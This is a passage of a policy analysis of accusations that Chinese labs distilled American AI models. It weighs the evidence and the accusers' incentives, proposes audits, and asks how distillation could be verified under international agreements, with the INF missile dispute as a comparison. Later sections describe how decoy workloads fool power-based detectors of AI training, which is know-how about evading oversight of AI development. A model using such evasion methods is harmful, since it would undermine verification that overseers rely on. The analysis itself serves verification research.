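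The agencies' account suggests that this would hurt honest customers more than distillers. They wrote that the Chinese companies have "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". A lab could include 200 problems with known answers in its daily traffic. If Claude's accuracy on them fell from 90% to 80%, the drop would be almost five times the standard error, and the lab would notice within a day. A small company that uses Claude to answer customers' questions probably runs no such test. If Claude instead changed its reasoning but still answered correctly, the lab would find the change harder to detect because accuracy would stay the same.

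The third recommendation was that model providers, cloud companies and API aggregators share intelligence. SecureWorld noted that the agencies did not say who would organise this or what legal protection the participants would have.

### Reasons for withholding evidence

Accusers have sensible reasons for secrecy. If Anthropic published the detail that linked 3,000 accounts, such as an unusual version number in their requests, the distiller could quickly change it. OpenAI likewise cited security when it withheld its technical evidence about Moonshot. But detection methods lose their value over time, so a provider gives away little by describing how it recognised software that a distiller no longer uses.

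Providers also keep evidence secret to protect customers' privacy. The prompts in a reseller's account may include medical questions, company code or passwords from people who had nothing to do with distillation. Publishing the prompts would harm those people, and a provider may have promised not to. But providers can be selective about protecting privacy. Anthropic publicly described one Kimi user's surveillance data, but published none of the conversations behind its claim about Qwen's training.

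Intelligence agencies also have sources to protect. Suppose only six engineers at a company can open a settings file. If the NSA published the file, the company would know that one of the six had leaked it or that someone had broken into one of their computers. The agencies marked their advisory TLP:CLEAR, a label for documents that anyone may share, so they must have left out whatever they considered sensitive.

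These reasons are genuine, but a company or agency with weak evidence could give the same ones, so outsiders can't treat secrecy as a sign that the evidence is strong.

### What the accusers stand to gain

Outsiders also discount the accusations because the accusers benefit from them. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with Chinese developers that give away their models or sell access cheaply. If customers or governments regard those models as stolen, the American companies may win business.

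They also want things from the US government. In a February post, Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for export controls on chips, because a Chinese lab's success looks like proof that the controls have failed unless people know how much the lab took from American models. That may be right, but the argument depends on a large estimate of how much Chinese labs gain from distillation, the claim with the least evidence. According to Caixin's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic strongly championed the government's investigation.

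A specialist in Chinese intellectual-property compliance told Caixin that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. In a lawsuit, the accused company could demand the logs and have an expert challenge them, but it has no such opportunity when the accusation is made in a letter to a senator.

The government had its own reasons for publishing its accusations when it did, but those reasons don't make the accusations false. Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* suggested that approaching talks between the US and China on AI security explained the advisory's timing. The April memo also came shortly before Trump's planned trip to Beijing. KEYT, a Californian television station, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has threatened sanctions against Chinese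 companies that distil American models.

Each provider has conflicting interests, too. When Anthropic reported that Alibaba had made 151 million exchanges with Claude, it also told its customers and investors that its defences had failed on a huge scale. A company would be unlikely to invent that, but it would be more tempted to exaggerate how much the replies helped Alibaba, because doing so would not embarrass it further.

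### Replies from China and from American companies

China's government rejected the advisory within a day. The Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and said the US was politicising a normal technical and commercial issue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The Associated Press (2026) reported that the ministry also accused the US of "anxiety and double standards" and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the US used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The foreign ministry complained of smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). The Next Web reported that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

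The ministry had made a similar statement in July about Kimi K3. The Georgetown centre that Toner heads translated *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, and observed that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that both countries' companies distil widely. These positions aren't strictly contradictory, since distillation can be common without Chinese companies having used it on American models, but the argument that it is common sounds like a defence of what the ministry denied.

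The ministry did not address the specific charges in either of its arguments. Musk's admission about xAI supports the complaint about double standards but is irrelevant to whether Moonshot collected Fable 5's replies. DeepSeek's reply in Nature was much more useful because the company said where R1's first worked solutions came from, a claim that evidence could contradict.

Some American companies also objected, more to the proposed remedies than to the facts. On 24 July Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a letter that Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed. Caixin reports that the letter urged policymakers not to confuse legitimate model development with unauthorised data collection, and to deal with unlawful extraction through narrow legal and commercial rules. The signatories have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to companies that train models, and Meta said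 it had relied on distillation throughout the training of an open-weight model it released in August.

An analyst quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, said that beliefs about distillation were shaping US policy "whether fully substantiated or not". That description fits the past two years, in which Congress and the White House repeatedly acted on or restated charges without publishing the evidence.

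### How far the accusers confirm one another

The accusations look stronger when several organisations make them. The three providers' reports of February 2026 are decent evidence that people collect American models' outputs in bulk, but weaker evidence about which companies do it, because Google named none.

Agreement between accusers is also weaker evidence when they share information. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each attribute a campaign to the wrong company 10% of the time. If they investigate separately and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about a given campaign 1% of the time. If OpenAI accepts Anthropic's conclusion without investigating, both will be wrong 10% of the time. The real situation is probably between these two cases, since the companies share technical indicators but also have their own logs.

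The US agencies weren't fully independent of the providers. In April the White House promised to warn American AI companies about foreign distillation and help them coordinate against it, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. Some of the agencies' details match Anthropic's February post, including MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, so it would be a mistake to count that incident twice.

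Other details suggest that the agencies had more than Anthropic's material. They accused StepFun, which Anthropic had not named in its main reports, and left out Xiaomi and SenseTime, which Anthropic had named. They also listed Gemini and Grok models, whose traffic neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can see. The advisory is therefore partly independent support for the claims about access and attribution, at least for the five companies that both Anthropic and the agencies named.

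In July, Bessent said that the government had found watermarks from American models in many Chinese ones, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*. A real match, checked with the watermark's secret key, would be far better evidence that the Chinese models were trained on American models' output than anything in the passages on DeepSeek and Moonshot. But to make the claim convincing, he would need to identify the watermark, the models and the false positive rate. Bessent spoke before Anthropic announced Claude's watermark. He may have meant Google's SynthID-Text, or used "watermark" loosely for stock phrases and identity slips.

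Jamestown thought that Chinese research corroborated Bessent. Researchers led by a team at the Chinese Academy of Sciences had pushed models into dropping their trained identities, after which Qwen-Max called itself Claude and DeepSeek-V3 said that OpenAI had created it. Their results are more credible because they have no obvious reason to favour the American side. But web text can also cause these identity slips, and they can't confirm that anyone found a watermark.

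### Delayed releases in autumn 2026

Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese developers' releases had been delayed after American companies tightened access to their models. This is evidence about how much the developers gained from distillation, which nobody can measure from logs. The more they depended on distilling Claude and GPT, the longer losing access should delay their next models.

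Shortages of advanced chips, larger models that take longer to train, or ordinary engineering trouble could also explain the delays. AI companies everywhere miss release dates, and there are only a handful of leading Chinese developers, so a few delays in one season may be a coincidence.

The two main explanations also overlap, because a lab that can't collect a rival's replies has to generate training data on its own chips. Suppose a lab needs all 10,000 of its chips for 40 days to train its next model. If it must use 2,000 of them to generate data it used to get from Claude, the same training run takes 50 days. The lab's engineers could truthfully blame the ten-day delay on a shortage of chips, even though there would have been no delay if they had kept their access to Claude.

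Comparing developers would help separate the effects of a chip shortage from those of lost access to American models. A chip shortage should delay labs with similar numbers of chips by similar amounts, whether or not they distilled American models. Lost access should delay the heaviest distillers most, and should harm the skills they had been copying, such as coding, more than those they had developed themselves. An analyst would also need to know when each lab lost access and how much data it had already stored, since a lab with six months' worth of saved replies shouldn't slow down in the first month.

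Without such comparisons, the delays make the claim of gain somewhat more plausible, but they are too weak as evidence to support the agencies' view that distillation is the core of how these companies build models.

### Disclosures that would let outsiders check

Accusers could publish much more without revealing their methods or sources. For each teacher model they listed, the agencies could start by giving the first and last month in which they believe a company used it, and the exact version of the student model it helped train. This would resolve the confusion about R1, and it would expose a source only if very few people knew the dates.

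A provider could let an independent auditor inspect a random sample of the accounts it counted. Suppose the auditor examines 200 of 25,000 accounts and finds that ten, or 5%, belonged to honest customers. The best estimate for the whole group would then be 1,250 accounts, with a plausible range of roughly 600 to 2,250. The auditor could report those numbers without publishing anyone's prompts. The provider could also publish a cryptographic hash of its logs every day, so that the auditor could check whether it had added invented exchanges after a dispute began.

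A blind trial would help outsiders judge a provider's attributions. The auditor could recruit four companies, have them open 20 accounts in total through resellers, and ask the provider to say which company was behind each one. The provider could expect to get five right by guessing, so a score of 19 would support its claims of "high confidence" in other cases, while a score of eight would be only slightly better than chance. The companies would need to try to hide as real distillers do, or the trial would overstate the provider's accuracy.

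To test whether a model's replies were used for training, a provider could give the auditor the replies it sent to the suspected accounts, along with a comparison set, and the auditor could test both on K3 or another open-weight model. Bessent's department could ask the auditor to check its claimed watermark matches against decoy keys.

A provider could even produce some evidence about how much a competitor gained. CNAS is right that repeating a full training run would cost far too much, but fine-tuning is much cheaper. Anthropic could take V3-Base, whose weights are public, and fine-tune one copy on the replies it says DeepSeek collected and another on a similar amount of openly available data. It could then publish both copies' test scores. The difference in scores would show whether the replies were good enough to matter much, though it wouldn't measure what DeepSeek gained, because DeepSeek's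 engineers may have filtered the replies or used them only for grading.

The accused companies could also answer the charges with evidence. DeepSeek says the few thousand worked solutions it used at the start of R1's training came from R1-Zero, whose weights it has published. It could show an auditor the solutions, the original outputs its staff prepared them from, and the dated records of the computing jobs that generated those outputs. This wouldn't rule out other uses of OpenAI's models, but it would address the most important part of the accusation about R1's reasoning.

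## What company detection implies for detection between states

A provider can ban a customer on suspicion alone, but a state that accuses another of breaking an agreement has to persuade other governments. It therefore needs evidence that people outside the company can check. The table compares the main disputes by that standard, along with DeepSeek's openly described distillation of R1. It lists only claims that public evidence supports reasonably well.

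| Case | Who observed it | Who ran the teacher | Claims supported | Time to detection | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's use of Claude, 2025 | Anthropic | Anthropic | access, attribution | not disclosed | OpenAI, which agreed that it had used Claude |
| DeepSeek's use of OpenAI's models | OpenAI, Microsoft | OpenAI | access, attribution | not disclosed | outsiders could test R1, but only with OpenAI's hidden traces |
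| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February 2026 | Anthropic, unnamed partners | Anthropic, cloud partners | access, attribution | not disclosed, though MiniMax's campaign was still active | the partners, in part |
| Gemini campaign, February 2026 | Google | Google | access | real time, according to Google | nobody outside Google |
| Alibaba, 2026 | Anthropic | Anthropic, cloud partners | access, attribution | within seven weeks of the first exchanges in the June letter | US agencies, perhaps |
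| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Anthropic, OpenAI, US agencies, outside researchers | Anthropic, OpenAI | access, attribution, some signs of training use | not disclosed, but OpenAI took about four weeks from first activity to shutdown | anyone can test K3, but only the providers can read the logs |
| US advisory on six companies | NSA, CISA and FBI | mostly American providers | access, attribution | not disclosed | nobody outside the government and the providers |
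| xAI's use of OpenAI's models | Elon Musk, under oath | OpenAI | access, attribution, training use | no reported detection | anyone can read the testimony |
| R1's six students | DeepSeek, which published the method | DeepSeek | all four | none needed | anyone can measure the gain |

### Two readings of the record

One reading is that large distillation campaigns can be detected. Anthropic linked thousands of accounts to a handful of companies, even when the companies used resellers. A large campaign needs many accounts and employees, and over millions of requests somebody is likely to reuse a payment card or paste in an internal file name. A state that distilled on the scale Anthropic accuses Alibaba of would probably make similar mistakes.

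The other reading is that detection works only on the provider's own servers. Whenever a company in the table detected distillation and named a culprit, it had records from the computers that ran the teacher model. The outside researchers who examined K3 had only the model and said they could not establish distillation. Evidence that a developer had trained on another model's outputs was strong only when someone at the developer disclosed it. The table omits every campaign that nobody noticed, so we can't use it to estimate what share of campaigns providers catch.

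Zhipu's case suggests a small correction to this second reading. Anthropic learned that Zhipu had distilled another American company's model because Zhipu used Claude to grade the answers. The investigator therefore doesn't need to run the teacher model, but does need records from a company that the distiller relied on and could not control. A government can often choose which companies its labs rely on, so the second reading is still the safer guide to what states could detect.

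### Three ways to get the data

Suppose states A and B agree to limit the training of new models but let companies keep selling access to existing ones. A lab in A wants to train a new model on a stronger model's replies, and B's inspectors want to find out whether it is doing so.

The lab could send its requests to a provider in B. B's government could then ask the provider for the accounts, payments, network addresses and prompts. Anthropic and OpenAI used the same kinds of records, so their methods would work almost unchanged. A state could hide its lab better than the accused companies hid themselves, for example by issuing genuine identity documents to invented people and setting up real businesses in third countries, but it could not hide the prompts from the provider.

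Even so, B would have evidence only of the access and who was behind it. Buying replies doesn't break an agreement that limits training, so B would have a reason to request an inspection but no proof of a violation.

The lab could instead use a provider in A, with its own government's approval. That provider would have complete logs, but B's inspectors could read them only if the agreement gave them the right. The lab would be a welcome customer and would not need false names, stolen cards or proxies, so even the full logs would lack many of the clues that exposed the commercial campaigns. From outside, inspectors would see only ordinary service. If A's government told the provider not to record the lab's requests, B would be unlikely to notice. Publishing a hash of the logs every day would expose later changes to them, but not requests that the provider never recorded.

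The lab could also run the teacher on its own computers, in which case there may be no outside company with records. DeepSeek used 5,000 chip-hours to create about 800,000 examples. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. At DeepSeek's rate, a lab could generate that many replies in about 940,000 chip-hours, or four days on 10,000 chips. A larger teacher would take longer, but a state could still finish between two inspections. Even in a declared data centre, B's inspectors might see only that the chips were running a model.

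A lab's situation resembles the disputes between companies only when it buys access to the teacher from a foreign provider. That provider wants to catch the distiller and answers to a different government. When the provider is domestic or the lab runs the teacher itself, the party with the records is on the distiller's side.

Open-weight teacher models lag behind closed ones, so a Chinese lab that wants the newest skills has to risk appearing in an American company's logs. Because an American lab can get the strongest models at home, China would learn very little about distillation in the United States from its own providers' logs. It might therefore refuse an agreement that relied on logs for enforcement.

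### Limits on training computation

Researchers have published several proposals for verifying AI agreements, most of them designed to find forbidden training or hidden data centres. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods, including satellite images, customs records, whistleblowers and inspections of chip factories. It leaves the detection of unauthorised inference to future work. Inference means running a trained model to get answers, which is how distillation data is generated.

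This gap would matter under the draft agreement between the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The draft defines a training run as a computation that optimises a model's parameters. Creating DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would not count as a training run. Fine-tuning a student model on them would, but the run could be too small to need approval.

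The draft measures training in FLOP, the basic arithmetic operations that chips perform. It bans new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models above 10²³, and requires inspectors to approve any run above 10²². By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for every token. For DeepSeek's largest student, with 70 billion parameters and 4.3 billion tokens of examples, one pass through the data takes

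6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (4.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Five passes would still be below the level that requires approval. The draft also lets people keep up to 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside declared facilities. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 of these chips could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week. At that speed, one pass would take less than a day and a half, although the model would barely fit in the chips' memory. The same chips could generate the examples in about two weeks at DeepSeek's rate.

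Scher and colleagues put the approval threshold at 10²² operations partly because models trained with so little computation have so far appeared harmless. But a distilled student whose last training run falls below that threshold can be far more capable than those models, because it starts from a base model that took much more computation to train and learns from a teacher that may have taken more still. The draft does restrict research into better training methods, but a lab can use existing methods to fine-tune an old model on answers from someone else's model.

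The draft would be much more effective against larger runs. For any run above 10²² FLOP, the developer has to give inspectors all of its training data and code, and can use only techniques on an approved list. The draft includes data generation among the methods used to create advanced models, so the parties could leave distillation off the approved list. Inspectors could search the training data for another model's replies, test them for watermarks and ask where they came from.

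### Checking what the chips are doing

Once a state has declared its data centres, inspectors can try to tell training from inference without reading anyone's data. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power a single Nvidia H200 chip drew while running different programs. From five seconds of measurements, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, and a version of the classifier built to resist these disguises still caught at least 99% of the training under three of them. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, a June 2026 study, attempts a similar classification using measurements the chips already report, so it doesn't slow them down.

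*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found more serious problems. The researchers built five programs that draw power in the same rhythm as training but don't train anything, one of which simply answers requests in regular waves. Three detection rules all classified the five programs as training in at least 97% of the recordings. A state could therefore run decoys to overwhelm inspectors with false alarms, and an honest company with an unusual service might trigger some by accident. Two of the rules also caught a real form of training, in which the chips don't work in step, only 59% and 47% of the time.

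Even a perfect classifier of training and inference would label a teacher model generating training data as inference, because that is what the teacher is doing. Inspectors could learn more from how the requests arrive. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on saving computing time, describes how generating practice answers for reinforcement learning differs from running a commercial service. Customers' requests arrive unpredictably, but a developer sends practice tasks in batches, controls their order and often repeats them. Requests for distillation data might show the same pattern, but so would those from a library summarising a million documents overnight, and a distiller could easily spread out its requests to look like those of ordinary customers.

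Another proposal, from Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, is to limit the connections between groups of chips so that they can send text to customers but can't efficiently train a model together. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other and a very slow one to the outside. A connection slow enough to prevent shared training could still carry all of DeepSeek's distillation data. At about four bytes per token, that data comes to around 17 gigabytes. When chips train a 70-billion-parameter model together, the adjustments they exchange at each step can take up 140 gigabytes before compression.

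Scher and Thiergart focus on pretraining and say that agreements may later have to cover inference or post-training. They consider monitoring inference difficult because inspectors would have to know about every copy of the model. Their most promising idea is to keep a model's weights inside a data centre and monitor that data centre closely. This can't work for a model like Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download.

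### Matching outputs to training data

Inspectors could directly establish that a student model was trained on a teacher model's answers if they could see both those answers and the student's training data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that could provide both. States would declare large uses of AI chips, including the models, the training data, and the prompts and answers from commercial use. Secure computers would check these declarations without revealing the contents to the other side, for example by rerunning a sample of the work to see whether the result matches. The same computers could search a student's training data for a teacher's answers.

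*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that could supply part of this evidence by recording all traffic in and out of a group of AI chips for later checks. If inspectors kept fingerprints of everything a teacher model produced, they could look for the same text in a training set without storing the originals. Exact matches would be convincing, but paraphrasing the answers would remove these matches.

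Baker and colleagues designed their system for activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A project at the low end of that range, with two thousand chips running for two months, would use about 2.9 million chip-hours, and DeepSeek's data generation would come to less than 0.2% of that. They also say that inspectors could check compliance with a rule that applies to 90% of a model's training data, but not necessarily with one that applies to all of it. Fine-tuning data could easily fit into the unchecked part. DeepSeek says it pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, and Epoch AI estimates that R1's fine-tuning set had 6.4 billion, or about 0.04% as many.

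Many of these technologies don't exist yet or are untested against a determined state. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed 20 ways of governing inference and found that 15 use technology already in commercial service. None was adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the boundary between training and inference may become unreliable as the two come to look more alike on the chips.

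### Whistleblowers and inspections of developers

People inside a lab can reveal what data it used even when no outside company has records. Wasil and colleagues suggest inspections in which a team interviews a developer's staff, audits its documents and perhaps reviews its code. Inspectors might find training scripts or answers saved from another model. Wasil and colleagues warn that a state could move the work to an organisation that it hasn't registered as an AI developer.

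Whistleblowers could point inspectors to the right building. Wasil and colleagues cite the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays people who report financial misconduct between 10% and 30% of the resulting penalties. It paid a total of $83 million to three people who reported the bank Merrill Lynch. Baker and colleagues say that such programmes need little new technology, but that their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Very few people may know that a model was distilled, since a small team could generate and filter the data without telling the engineers who train the student model where it came from.

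The agreement would also have to prohibit distillation. Musk regarded the practice as common, so he could admit to distilling OpenAI's models. An engineer who sees nothing unusual about a folder of Claude's answers has no reason to report it, and a state has no reason to protect an employee who reports legal conduct.

### Provider logs as intelligence

Provider logs could help governments find forbidden training as well as distillation. Anthropic argues that providers see real-world uses of AI that even governments cannot, and that researchers inadvertently disclose secrets to its models. It says one request that DeepSeek forwarded to Claude included the specifications, organisational structure and strategic aims of a Chinese technology company's flagship AI programme. It also says Zhipu's employees switched from Fable to an older Claude model and a rival's model expressly because they thought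 those models' safeguards were weaker.

Engineers who ask a foreign model for help with their training runs, as Anthropic says SenseTime's engineers did, may reveal how many chips a run uses and when it started. Under an agreement that limits training, these details could be better evidence than a large number of distillation requests, because they describe the training that the agreement restricts.

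Providers can also search for this kind of activity deliberately. Anthropic examined 30 days of requests linked to state institutions in adversary countries and found about 35 research projects. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some could also have had military uses. A treaty inspector who searched the same way would have to read a lot of innocent work to find a few suspicious requests.

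The strongest objection is that the accuser's own companies hold the logs. If the United States accused a Chinese lab on the basis of Anthropic's records, China would have to trust an American company that competes with that lab and an American government that can pressure the company. China would also know that American officials had chosen which records to show. Baker and colleagues list this among the general weaknesses of intelligence, which is harder for third parties to verify than inspections are.

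Using the logs this way would also give people reason to stop producing them. A government that saw its engineers' questions to Claude quoted in an accusation would probably forbid them to use foreign models. Honest customers in other countries might leave too if they thought an intelligence agency could read their prompts. CNAS says an American law, the Stored Communications Act, already limits how providers can share customers' content and records, and asks the government to clarify which distillation signals companies may share with each other.

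The logs would be more useful as a tip than as proof. If Anthropic's records suggested that a lab was training a model above the agreed limit in a particular data centre, the US government could request a challenge inspection, a short-notice inspection that Scher and colleagues include in their draft. If the inspectors found the training run, nobody would need to trust Anthropic. If they found nothing, the lab might have moved the work, or Anthropic might have been wrong. Either way, the US would have lost some credibility and would probably want better evidence before asking again.

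### The INF missile dispute

The United States has previously accused another state of breaking a treaty while withholding much of its evidence. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors from each side visited the other's bases and factories until 2001. After that, the parties relied mainly on satellites and other intelligence.

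In July 2014 the US State Department reported that Russia had broken the treaty by flight-testing a banned cruise missile. It did not publicly name the missile or say when and how Russia had tested it, although it gave Russia more detail in private. Russia denied the charge. American officials first publicly used the missile's Russian designation, 9M729, in late 2017.

In November 2018 Dan Coats, the director of national intelligence, finally explained how the US believed Russia had hidden the violation. Russia had fired the missile more than 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty permitted for a missile meant for ships or aircraft. It had then fired the same missile a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. Each test might have looked legal on its own, but together they showed that Russia had a mobile missile with a banned range. NATO's members publicly backed the finding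 a few days later. In January 2019 Russia displayed what it said was the missile's container and claimed the missile could fly only 480 kilometres. The US left the treaty that August.

Distillation could create the same difficulty under a training limit. One company in a state might legally generate a million answers, and another might legally fine-tune a small model on them. An inspector who saw only one of these activities would find nothing wrong. The accusing state would have to connect the two, and might be unable to explain how it did so without exposing a source.

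The dispute also suggests that allies can accept an accusation before the public sees the full evidence, because governments can share secrets with each other. But their agreement didn't persuade Russia to give up the missile, and people without access to the secrets still had little way to judge who was right.

The comparison fails in several ways. The INF Treaty set a clear limit that both countries had accepted, but no treaty forbids a Chinese company from distilling an American model. The main evidence about Russia's missile came from the US government's own intelligence, while much of the evidence about distillation comes from companies that compete with the accused. A missile's range is also easier to define than how much one model gains from training on another's answers.

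Distillation should be easier to check in one respect. Russia controlled access to its missile, but anyone can download K3 and test it, and the US can't prevent a neutral country from doing so.

The accuser would have to release its evidence much faster than the US did with Russia, because AI developers replace their leading models every few months. More than four years passed between the first public US charge and Coats's explanation, and the 9M729 missile was still in service by then. If the US took as long to explain its charge against Moonshot, it would publish the details in late 2030.
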